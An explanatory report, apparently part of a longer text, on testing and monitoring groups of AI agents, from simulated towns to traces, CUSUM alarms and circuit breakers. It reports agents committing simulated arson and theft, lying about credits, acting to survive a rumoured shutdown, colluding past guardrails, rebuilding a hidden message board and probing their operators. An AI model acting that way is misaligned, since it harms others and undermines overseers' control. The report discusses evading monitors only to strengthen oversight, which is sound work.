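In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test that varied team size from 10 to 80 agents. Anthropic told each team to build a text-based fantasy browser game and gave it 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. The test covered five Anthropic models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview).

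Agents submitted their work as pull requests, proposed changes that become part of the program once someone merges them. The share of pull requests that were merged fell as the teams grew, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In teams of 80, agents running on these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but completed few of them. Many of the changes conflicted with each other, and the agents then abandoned them.

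Population size matters because a change is more likely to conflict with another when more changes are open. If any two open changes have a 1 per cent chance of conflicting, a change has a 91 per cent chance of avoiding conflict with nine others, but only a 45 per cent chance with 79 others. Most changes would then conflict even if the agents were no worse at programming. Group size also mattered in the majority experiments described earlier, where small groups could agree and large ones often could not.

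Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes even in large teams, mainly because their agents hardly worked together. Anthropic measured this with a score for code sharing. If an agent wrote a fraction *w* of a file, other agents wrote 1 − *w*, and the agent's score over all its files is

Σ *w*(1 − *w*) / Σ *w*

An agent that wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another scores 0.18. A score of zero means nobody else touched its files. The typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent kept nearly complete ownership of its files, so its changes had little to conflict with. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high share of merged changes and relatively high code sharing.

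Agents can reasonably avoid conflict by working separately if the parts of a job are independent. This approach could fail on a program where every feature depends on a common file, and a tester who looked only at merged changes would have no warning.

Neither measure showed whether the team achieved its goal. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players. Anthropic also tried assigning roles in advance or appointing one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference. Anthropic averaged the results over three kinds of prompt and didn't state how often it repeated each combination, so small differences between models could be due to chance. The steep fall for the two older models is more convincing because it appeared as the teams grew and matches the large number of unfinished changes.

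### Emergence World

Anthropic's teams worked for half a day, whereas *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The town had more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall where agents could vote on new rules. Agents had to earn credits to restore their energy, and those that ran out died. They had more than 120 tools, including three that let them punch, steal and set fire to buildings. The rules banned all three acts, along with deception and hoarding.

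The researchers ran five copies of the town. In each of the first four, all ten agents used the same model, with a different model for each town. In the fifth, the agents used a mixture of the four models. The crime figures in the table come from Emergence AI's web page, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
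| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

The crime totals can mislead because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. Ten Gemini agents committed about 4.6 crimes per agent per day over 15 days, and ten Grok agents committed at least as many per agent per day over four days. GPT-5-mini's low total is also weak evidence that it is safe, since its agents failed to do what they needed to survive.

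Press and company figures differ in places. Verdict, a business news site, gives 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts for the Gemini town. That adds up to 618, which is consistent with the company's total of 683 if the other 65 crimes were thefts. The gap is harder to explain for the mixed town, where Akkil and colleagues count 237 successful punches, thefts and arsons, while the web page gives 352 crimes. The two totals may come from different runs or different definitions of a crime.

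Crimes were also an incomplete measure of bad behaviour. In the Claude town, the researchers confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits by claiming to have none when the records showed it had some, more than in any other town. They used a language model to find possible lies and then checked its findings against the records. In the mixed town, they could confirm only 12 of 28 suspected deceptions. Some of the rest were true reports of another agent's theft or arson.

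### Whether the model caused the difference

Emergence AI ran each version of the town several times and found the same general pattern, but it published only one representative run of each. Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about the models. A reader cannot separate the effect of a model from chance using the published figures alone.

Suppose a tester runs the town once with each of two models, and the agents survive with the first and die with the second. If the models were equally good and one run ended badly, it would be the second model's run half the time. If the tester ran each model four times and four of the eight runs ended badly, equally good models would produce such a clean split only 1 time in 35. So if Emergence AI ran each town at least four times and the survival results never changed, luck is an unlikely explanation for the contrast between Claude and Grok.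 Judging smaller differences would require the figures from every run.

The mixed town is the most interesting part of the experiment, but its evidence is the weakest. Emergence AI emphasises that Claude agents committed crimes there and none in their own town, and concludes that a safe agent can learn bad habits from its neighbours. However, the mixed town had only two Claude agents, which took 8,168 actions between them, and one of the two committed all three crimes. Only one of the 12 Claude agents across the two towns committed any crimes. If the neighbours made no difference, there would still be a one-in-six chance that this agent was in the mixed town.

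Grok agents changed much more, and for the better. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to the influence of more law-abiding neighbours, but it could also be because each agent had its own role or because the Grok town lasted only four days.

Agents running on the same model in the same town could also behave very differently. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 crimes between them, while the third committed three. The crime total for Gemini in this town therefore mostly reflects the behaviour of two agents.

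Crime in the mixed town may have levelled off because most of the agents were dead. According to the company's web page, the crime total stopped rising when seven of the ten had died. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents showed restraint or that the behaviour had reached its limit, but the deaths are a simpler explanation.

Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in how people interpret these results. According to Verdict, the company builds agents for businesses and the software that coordinates them, and its chief executive, Satya Nitta, argues that safeguards inside the models will never be enough. He recommends a separate layer based on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system cannot take certain actions. The experiment supports part of his argument, since agents often broke rules that the researchers had written into their prompts and tool descriptions.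 It does not measure how well a separate layer would work, because no town had one that blocked the criminal tools. Such a layer could have stopped every arson, but the lies about credits would have been much harder to block because agents told them in ordinary messages.

### The September test with planned attacks

The company's second experiment, Emergence World 2, added shocks and used larger models. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes eight towns that started from the same state on 29 June. Seven ran on one model each, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth used a mix of models. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, also counts eight simulations. Barkley (2026), in the Bloomberg report *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated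 experiment*, counts seven towns and may have left out the mixed one.

The researchers left the agents alone at first and then staged three attacks through channels that the agents used every day:

- On day 4, messages offered free credits to agents that ran a piece of code. One message appeared to come from another resident.
- On day 10, a false notice from the town hall claimed that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI projects, including the town.
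- On day 13, a tool appeared in five public places that let anyone search the other agents' private diaries. The notice openly stated that the data came from a break-in.

An agent can detect the first attack by checking the sender, and the second by looking for other reports. The third involves no deception, so it tests what agents do with access they know is improper. According to Qubit, some agents recognised the fraud in the first attack and fell for it anyway. Barkley reports that agents accepted false information without checking it, and that they looked for ways to survive when they believed humans might end the experiment.

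The towns again differed by model. TIC's en la Web's *Lo que Emergence World 2 enseña sobre agentes de IA* (2026), a Spanish blog post, reports that up to about 55 per cent of messages in the Gemini town were unintelligible to human observers, compared with less than 5 per cent in the Qwen and Mistral towns. The Grok town lasted less than half the planned time.

The design makes it hard to tell what the attacks caused. Every town that lasted long enough received all three, so a change after day 10 could come from the false notice, the earlier fraud or ten days of living together. A few towns without attacks, and a few with only one, would have separated these causes. Barkley describes a single 16-day trial. If there was only one, the differences between models could again be due to chance.

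### Validity of large simulations

Testers usually have to choose between large groups and long runs. Akkil and colleagues contrast their 15-day simulated towns with Project Sid, which put large populations of agents into the video game Minecraft but ran for only four hours. In Akkil and colleagues' mixed town, the two Claude agents took about 4,100 actions each. At that rate, a million agents would take about four billion actions per run, and testers would need more than one run.

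A company can save money by testing with a cheaper model than the one it plans to use. The first Emergence World used smaller models for this reason, and the researchers warn that the flagship models may produce different outcomes. The risk of a misleading result is greatest near a tipping point. In the example of the 2,000 shops, suppose the real model orders one extra carton for every 1,000 that the stock falls, and the substitute orders 0.4. A test of one shop would barely show the difference. In the group, *r* is 0.8 with the substitute and 2 with the real model, so the simulated warehouse recovers and the real one empties. The substitute may also fail in a different way from the real model. A company that used Opus 4.6 in place of Opus 4.8 in the game-building test would have prepared for conflicting changes, but the actual problem with Opus 4.8 was that the agents avoided working together.

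Alternatively, the tester can measure how a few hundred real agents react to different stock levels, fit a formula to their reactions and simulate a million shops with ordinary code. This takes little compute, so the tester can repeat the simulation thousands of times and find the point where *r* reaches 1. But the formula contains only the reactions that the tester measured, so it could not have predicted that OpenAI's agents would set up a message board. A sensible compromise is to use the formula for most shops and the real model for a few hundred, then increase the number of real agents and check whether the total changes.

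Simulated users create a similar problem. If one model plays all the customers, they may share tendencies that real customers lack, and they may be clearer about what they want or more patient than real customers are. Replaying records of real customers avoids this, but a recorded customer cannot react when the agent changes a price. Replay works best for checking that simulated customers behave like real ones under the old prices, before the tester relies on them to test new prices.

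Most simulations also lack institutions that restrain people, such as courts and reputations. A real wholesaler can phone a shop owner about a strange order or refuse further credit, so a simulation without these checks may make a collapse look more likely than it is. Leaving out fraudsters or agents from other companies may make it look less likely. Darius and colleagues add that systemic risks depend on the domain, because a failure may spread through a financial system in a way that has no equivalent elsewhere. Results from a simulated town with a police station are therefore weak evidence about a milk market.

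Agents may also behave differently if they recognise that they are in a simulation. Emergence AI reports that one agent, Mira, began to treat the human operators as experimental subjects and tested whether its posts could influence them. An agent that thinks the town is a game might burn down a bank it would otherwise leave alone, while one that thinks it is being tested might behave unusually well. Testers can check for this by running the same situation with more and less realistic details. If behaviour changes when only the names and prices become more realistic, the results probably depend on the setting.

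### Staged release

Since no simulation reproduces the whole market, a company can introduce its agents gradually and check for problems at each stage. It usually begins with shadow operation, in which the agents receive live data and propose orders that the software does not send. The company can add up the proposed orders of all 2,000 shops and compare the total with the wholesaler's stock. This would reveal the first 2,000 extra cartons in the example but not the next 4,000, because the agents' unsent orders never reduce the stock that they see.

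The company then lets a small share of shops place real orders. The table shows what happens at each share after the wholesaler loses 1,000 cartons, assuming that shops without agents do not react and no new milk arrives.

| Shops using agents | *r* | Total fall in stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | about 1,020 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1,250 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 5,000 |
| 50% or more | 1 or more | the warehouse empties |

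At 1 per cent, the agents add about 20 cartons. If each shop's daily order normally varies by about 10 cartons, independently of the others, the total varies by about 450, so nobody would notice the extra 20. Waiting longer at 1 per cent would not solve this. Even perfect measurement would show only a tiny effect, because the chain of reactions needs many agents to keep it going.

A comparison between shops with and without agents can miss the problem even at higher shares. If the agents empty the warehouse, all the shops run out of milk, and the two groups look equally bad. The company could instead introduce agents in every shop in one region that has its own warehouse, and compare that region with others. This tests what happens when every shop uses agents, but it might not reproduce the national result, since a region with 100 shops has an *r* of only 0.1 if its agents react to the same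 number of lost cartons.

Planned faults let the company look for problems before they happen by accident. The company could lower the stock figure that the agents receive by 1,000 while the milk stays in the warehouse, and count the extra orders. Dividing 1,000 by the total fall in the figure gives 0.8 when 10 per cent of shops use agents and 0.5 when 25 per cent do. A straight line through these two points reaches zero at 50 per cent, where the warehouse would empty. The company would have to repeat the fault on several days to get reliable figures, and real agents may not react so regularly. Still, the trend would give it a reason to stop well before half the shops had switched.

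A stopping rule fixes that decision before anyone has an interest in explaining away a bad result. The company might agree not to expand if a planned fault of 1,000 cartons leads to a total fall of more than 3,000. In the example, the release would pass at 25 per cent and stop at 40. Each stage must also last long enough for slow failures to appear. The agents in the GPT-5-mini town took several days to die out, so a trial of a few hours might have shown nothing wrong.

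The company also needs to prepare for shutting the agents down. If 800 agents stop at once, 800 shops may receive no milk the next morning, so a simple ordering rule should be ready to take over. Removing the faulty agents may not restore the earlier state. In the majority experiments, groups kept a position after the agents that had introduced it were gone.

All of this assumes that one company controls the release. Suppose five software companies each sell a purchasing agent to 12 per cent of the shops. Each company's release looks successful on its own, but together the agents buy for 60 per cent of the shops, and *r* is 1.2. Only the wholesaler, which receives every order, could see the combined effect.

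## Monitoring agents in operation

Tests before release cannot cover every situation, so companies also need records of what their agents do in live use. The record of one run can explain why an agent placed a strange order, but companies need figures for the whole group of agents to detect a shortage caused by 2,000 reasonable orders.

### What a trace has to record

Suppose the purchasing agent orders 480 cartons of milk instead of 48. To find out why, the owner needs a trace, the stored record of everything that went into and came out of the run. The open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes common names and formats for such records. It divides a trace into spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. A span records when the operation started and ended and which operation triggered it. The table draws on OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent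 and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

| What to record | What it could reveal | In the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested, and model that answered | The provider replaced the model behind a name | Two separate fields |
| Agent's ID and version | Someone changed the prompt or harness | Included if available |
| Temperature and seed | The run used unusual settings | Included if set |
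| Instructions and messages | A note from last week misled the agent | Off by default |
| Values sent to tools, and their results | The stock record was wrong | Off by default |
| Start and end times | A slow reply led to a second order | Part of every span |

By default, OpenTelemetry does not record the text an agent reads and writes, because this text is often sensitive and takes up a lot of storage. A default trace would therefore show that the agent called the ordering tool at 6.02 a.m., but not how many cartons it ordered or what it had read beforehand. For live systems with sensitive data or a large volume of records, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace.

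Even with the tool fields switched on, the span records a tool's result only when the call succeeds. After a failure, it gives a category such as "timeout", so an engineer who wants the exact error message the model received has to record the messages as well.

The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, recent versions added spans for document searches and whole workflows. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them there as of 21 August. Field names are likely to change after companies adopt them.

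When agents share files, the trace also has to show who created each file and from what source. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work in a shared digital environment. In 2025 one agent invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label giving the file's creator and source would have distinguished the empty file from a real export.

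### Replaying a run and running it again

An engineer with a full trace can go back over the order for 480 cartons in three ways.

| Method | Model outputs | Tool results | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recorded | Recorded | What happened, and would a new check have stopped it? |
| Resampling | New | Recorded | How often does the model make this choice from this text? |
| Rerun | New | New | Does the agent still do this under current conditions? |

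A replay generates nothing new, so it gives the same result every time. It can show that the stock record was wrong, or that a limit of 240 cartons would have blocked the order, but not whether the order was a fluke.

To test whether an agent ordered 480 cartons by mistake because of something in its input or by chance, an engineer can give the model the exact text it received just before the order and let it answer 100 times. If 97 answers repeat the order, something in the text probably leads to the mistake, and the engineer can remove one line at a time to find it. If only three do, the order was an unlucky draw, with a true rate between about 0.6 and 8.5 per cent. Recorded tool results can be used in the replay only until the model makes a tool call that is not in the trace. The test also needs the original model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

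A full rerun uses current prices and stock, so a normal order does not prove that the original problem is gone. The engineer also has to disconnect the ordering tool before the rerun, or the agent may buy more milk.

None of these methods works well when a group of agents causes the failure. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why investigators may fail to find the agent that caused an outcome: the record is incomplete, the decisive step is hard to identify, or no decisive step exists. Better records help with the first two. In the third case, many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm, as when each stage of a supply chain slightly amplifies the orders it receives.

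### Measures for a whole population

A chain with 2,000 shops can calculate the following figures every day from its order records and traces.

| Measure | Calculation | Possible problem | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Variance of orders ÷ variance of sales | Agents overreact to changes in demand | Shops now order weekly instead of daily |
| Concentration | Σ *s*ᵢ², where *s*ᵢ is wholesaler *i*'s share of orders | Agents are all moving to one wholesaler | Another wholesaler has closed |
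| Similarity | Correlation *r* between agents' choices | A shared mistake affects every shop | A bank holiday |
| Retry rate | Repeated requests ÷ original requests | A server is close to overload | A brief network fault |
| Contacts | Number of other agents that each agent reaches | Behaviour can spread through the group | A new feature for teamwork |

The chain should compare each figure with its own normal level. An amplification above 1 does not by itself indicate a problem, since the simple ordering rule described earlier already gives about 2.

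One way to measure concentration is to divide 1 by the sum of the squared shares. If three wholesalers receive 50, 30 and 20 per cent of orders, the squares add up to 0.38 and the result is 2.6, so the orders are about as spread out as they would be among 2.6 equal wholesalers. If the shares shift to 80, 15 and 5 per cent, the orders are more concentrated and the result falls to 1.5.

Measuring similarity directly would mean comparing almost two million pairs of shops. The chain can estimate it from the total instead. If *N* agents each have variance *s*², the earlier formula for correlated choices gives

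*r* = [Var(total)/(*Ns*²) − 1] / (*N* − 1)

Suppose each of the 2,000 agents orders from a certain wholesaler on half of all days. If they chose independently, the daily number of orders would have a standard deviation of about 22. If the chain measures a standard deviation of 100, the correlation between agents, *r*, is about 0.0095. Before calculating *r*, the chain should remove regular patterns, such as busy Fridays, which would otherwise count as similarity between agents.

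Two agents are linked if one sends the other a message or reads a file the other wrote. If links form at random, groups of connected agents stay small when agents have fewer than one contact each on average. With two contacts each on average, about 80 per cent of agents belong to one large group. Pan and colleagues want researchers to estimate from data how strongly failures spread along these links, instead of only drawing the network.

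This measure is especially useful for agents that are supposed to work alone, because they should have no contacts. Yet according to Anderson, OpenAI cleared the first message board in the Hugging Face incident without detecting it, and the agents later set it up again.

### Detecting a change

These figures vary from day to day, so the chain needs a rule for deciding when a rise is real. If it waits for one extreme day, it can miss a small but lasting increase. CUSUM (cumulative sum) can catch such an increase by adding up small excesses over time.

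Suppose the wholesaler's server normally receives 20 retries per 1,000 orders, with a standard deviation of 4. The chain subtracts 22 from each day's figure *x*ₜ (the average plus half a standard deviation) and keeps a running total that never falls below zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 22)

It raises an alarm when the total exceeds 20, or five standard deviations.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
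|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retries per 1,000 orders | 18 | 23 | 19 | 21 | 17 | 24 | 26 | 23 | 27 | 25 | 26 | 25 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 22 |

The retry rate rises on day 6, and the alarm goes off on day 12. A simple limit of three standard deviations above the average would be 32, and the rate never gets that high.

If daily figures are independent and normally distributed, these settings produce a false alarm about once in 930 days and take about ten days to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation. A lower threshold would detect the rise sooner but cause more false alarms. Even with these settings, a company that kept a separate chart for each of 10,000 shops would get about 11 false alarms a day.

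Pan and colleagues recommend this family of methods for AI systems, whose models and tools change over time, but warn that successive readings often depend on each other. When they do, one bad day makes the next more likely, and false alarms occur more often than calculated. The method also needs a sound baseline. If the agents have ordered too much since their release, it detects no change and raises no alarm.

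### Early-warning signals

CUSUM detects a change that has already begun. Some researchers hope to recognise an approaching collapse earlier, while the system's average still looks normal. A system near a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each reading resembles the previous one more closely, which can be measured as a rise in autocorrelation.

The wholesaler from the previous section shows why this could work. Each fall in its stock leads agents to place extra orders, which cause another fall *r* times as large. If small random shocks *e*ₜ keep arriving, the fall in round *t* is

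*x*ₜ = *rx*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

The autocorrelation between rounds equals *r*, and the variance is Var(*e*)/(1 − *r*²). As more shops adopt agents and *r* rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the variance grows from 1.04 to 2.8 times that of the shocks, and at *r* = 0.95 it is about 10 times. The autocorrelation and the variance therefore both rise before *r* reaches 1, when the warehouse empties.

A rise in autocorrelation is hard to detect from a small number of readings. With 50 readings, an estimate of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.12, which is too large to distinguish it from 0.6. The readings also have to be as frequent as the agents' reactions. If the agents respond to each other every few minutes, a daily stock figure will show almost no autocorrelation, even shortly before a collapse.

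The best evidence that warning signs can appear before a system shifts to a different state comes from ecology. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake and found warning signs more than a year before its food web had finished changing. There is also some support from psychology. In *Critical slowing down as early warning for the onset and termination of depression* (2014), van de Leemput and colleagues found that the moods people reported had higher autocorrelation and variance when a shift into or out of depression was more likely.

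Financial markets, which resemble a market of agents more closely than a lake does, provide evidence against the method. Guttal and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, found no rise in autocorrelation before major US stock-market crashes, although prices did become more variable. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, found in simulations that records chosen because they ended in collapse can show apparent warning signs even if the collapse happened by chance.

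Whether these signals work for language-model agents is still an open question. They are most likely to work when the system approaches its limit slowly, for example as more shops adopt agents. A false news report or an overnight change of model can push a group past its limit suddenly. Rising autocorrelation is therefore a reason to run a planned fault, as described earlier, but it is too weak a signal to justify stopping the agents.

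### Rare failures and false alarms

Monitoring single runs for harm can produce far more false alarms than correct detections when almost all runs are harmless. Suppose a company's agents complete ten million runs a day, ten of which are harmful. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others would find about ten harmful runs and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

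If *π* is the share of runs that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags, the probability that a flagged run is harmful is

*πc* / [*πc* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

In this example, about one flag in 1,000 is correct. Reviewing every flag at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours a day, the work of about 100 people. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in a million.

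A second, more expensive check can reduce the number of flagged runs that people have to review. If it keeps 95 per cent of the harmful runs and 1 per cent of the false alarms, about nine harmful runs and 100 false alarms remain, which people can review in about nine hours. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both models tend to flag harmless but unusual orders, the second check might keep 30 per cent of the false alarms, or 3,000. The studies of shared errors showed that choosing two different models is not enough to prevent this, so the company would have to measure how often the two make the same mistakes.

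Random samples can measure common errors and reveal kinds of failure that the detector was never designed to find, but they are likely to miss very rare failures. If 1 per cent of all orders are wrong in some minor way, a random sample of 1,000 of the ten million runs measures that rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. The same sample has only a 0.1 per cent chance of including any of the ten harmful runs.

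A company that keeps only some of its traces can choose which ones when a run starts or after it ends. At the start, it may know which model the agent uses but not whether the run will fail. If it waits until the end, it can keep the traces of every failed run and every unusually large order, but it has to store all the traces for a short time. It should also keep a random sample of ordinary runs for comparison.

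### The limits of human review

Human reviewers also miss problems, especially when nearly everything they check is fine. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers come to trust automated outputs too much, and how people who are repeatedly asked for approval start giving it by reflex. They recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

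A company can measure its reviewers' attention by secretly adding cases with known errors to their queue. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of these errors when they have plenty of time but 60 per cent at their normal workload, the 30-point difference is the effect of the workload. In the example above, the first detector caught 99 per cent of harmful runs, but reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the runs passed to them would find only about six of the day's ten.

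Grouping similar alarms saves time. A single wrong price in a wholesaler's catalogue might trigger 3,000 of 10,000 alarms, and one reviewer could deal with them together. But a harmful run can end up in a group of harmless ones that resemble it, so reviewers should check several cases from each group.

Reid and colleagues also advise against using a monitor's scores to train the agents it watches, because this could reward agents for avoiding detection instead of behaving well.

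### What developers have published

Developers' documents from 2026 show that they can process very large numbers of agent records, but give little evidence of how well monitoring works. Anthropic's analysis of more than a billion agent decisions in one month does not show how many failures such an analysis would catch. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have given early warning of the Hugging Face break-in, but to judge that estimate, outsiders would need to know how many false alarms the same monitoring produces on an ordinary day.

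Most of this monitoring seems to examine agents one at a time. Anderson writes that, to his knowledge, all current monitoring protocols look at the trajectories of individual agents, and he argues that many of these techniques will not work for groups. He says Anthropic's August 2026 risk report acknowledges that a particular situation can make agents misbehave even if they have no lasting harmful goal, but he believes the company still underestimates the chance of this happening to many agents at once. His examples come mostly from security tests and deliberate misuse, so they help show what monitoring can miss but are weaker evidence of how often it misses things.

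### Agents that cross company boundaries

When agents belong to different companies, nobody has all the records.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Everything its own agent read and did | Other shops' orders |
| Wholesaler | All the orders it receives | Why the agents placed them, and orders to its rivals |
| Model provider | Text from many shops that passes through its model | Actual deliveries, and agents on other models |

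A shortage may therefore look like an ordinary busy day to each of them. Afterwards, they may not be able to match the shop's record of a request with the wholesaler's record of an order.

Reid and colleagues propose that companies in a shared marketplace adopt common agent identities, each linked to a responsible owner whom other participants can verify. Each company would also sign the records of its own agents' actions, so that any later change to the records could be detected. A signature shows only that the company vouched for the record, not that the action took place.

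Even matching records can mean different things. In an example from the same report, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee for delivery on "03-07-2026", meaning 7 March. The supplier's agent reads this as 18 crates for 3 July. Both logs contain the same date and number, so participants also have to agree on what each field means.

The marketplace could then monitor the whole population for patterns such as prices that rise together or customers who all switch supplier at once. It would need data from every participant, and sharing current prices could help sellers keep prices high. The marketplace could reduce this risk by keeping the raw data to itself and publishing only delayed totals. The open web has no intermediary that could do this monitoring.

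Incident reports could spread knowledge between companies that share no marketplace. Existing collections, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, include only harms that have become public. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody collects the subtler failures that companies discover internally, and that companies are reluctant to report them because they fear for their reputations. Pan and colleagues want reports to include a measure of use, such as hours of operation or the number of tool calls. Ten duplicate orders would be a serious fault in a thousand orders but might not be worth fixing in a billion.

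### Automatic limits and shutdown

People may be too slow to stop a chain reaction between agents, so some responses have to be automatic. Reid and colleagues recommend multi-level circuit breakers that first slow the agents down and pause the whole system only if the problem continues. They also suggest a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, which gives others time to respond.

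The right response depends on its cost as well as the probability of harm. If a response costs *K* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds *K*/*L*. For example, if holding one order for a few minutes costs 10p and a harmful order would cost £400, holding the order is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 0.025 per cent. Even the detector whose flags are wrong 999 times in 1,000 therefore justifies a short hold while the second check runs. If pausing every agent costs £50,000 and would prevent a loss of £1 million, the probability has to exceed 5 per cent, so a single such flag is far from enough to justify the pause.

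Reid and colleagues advise operators to keep the exact trigger levels secret so that agents cannot adapt to them. But honest participants then can't plan for a pause, because they don't know what will cause one. An operator could publish what each level does and how long a pause can last, and keep only the trigger levels secret.

Stopping an agent may not stop other agents it has launched, for example to compare prices, so the shutdown signal has to reach them too. Reid and colleagues also recommend a time limit for every agent and a cap on the number of agents, in case the signal fails.

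Stopping many agents at once can do more harm than the original fault. Some agents may have paid for an order but not yet recorded the payment, so a replacement program could pay again. The company running the agents needs a list of unfinished actions before a replacement takes over.

The restart can cause a second problem. Suppose 2,000 shops each sell 30 cartons of milk a day and a false alarm stops their agents for one day. If no other program takes over, the shops sell from stock and then order two days' worth at once, so the wholesaler receives orders for 120,000 cartons instead of 60,000. Its own agent may treat this as a jump in demand and pass on an even larger order. The company could restart all the agents but spread the missing 60,000 cartons over five days, which would limit the daily increase to 12,000, provided the shops have enough milk in reserve. It should also mark these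 days in its records so that its forecasts and alarms don't treat the catch-up orders as ordinary demand.
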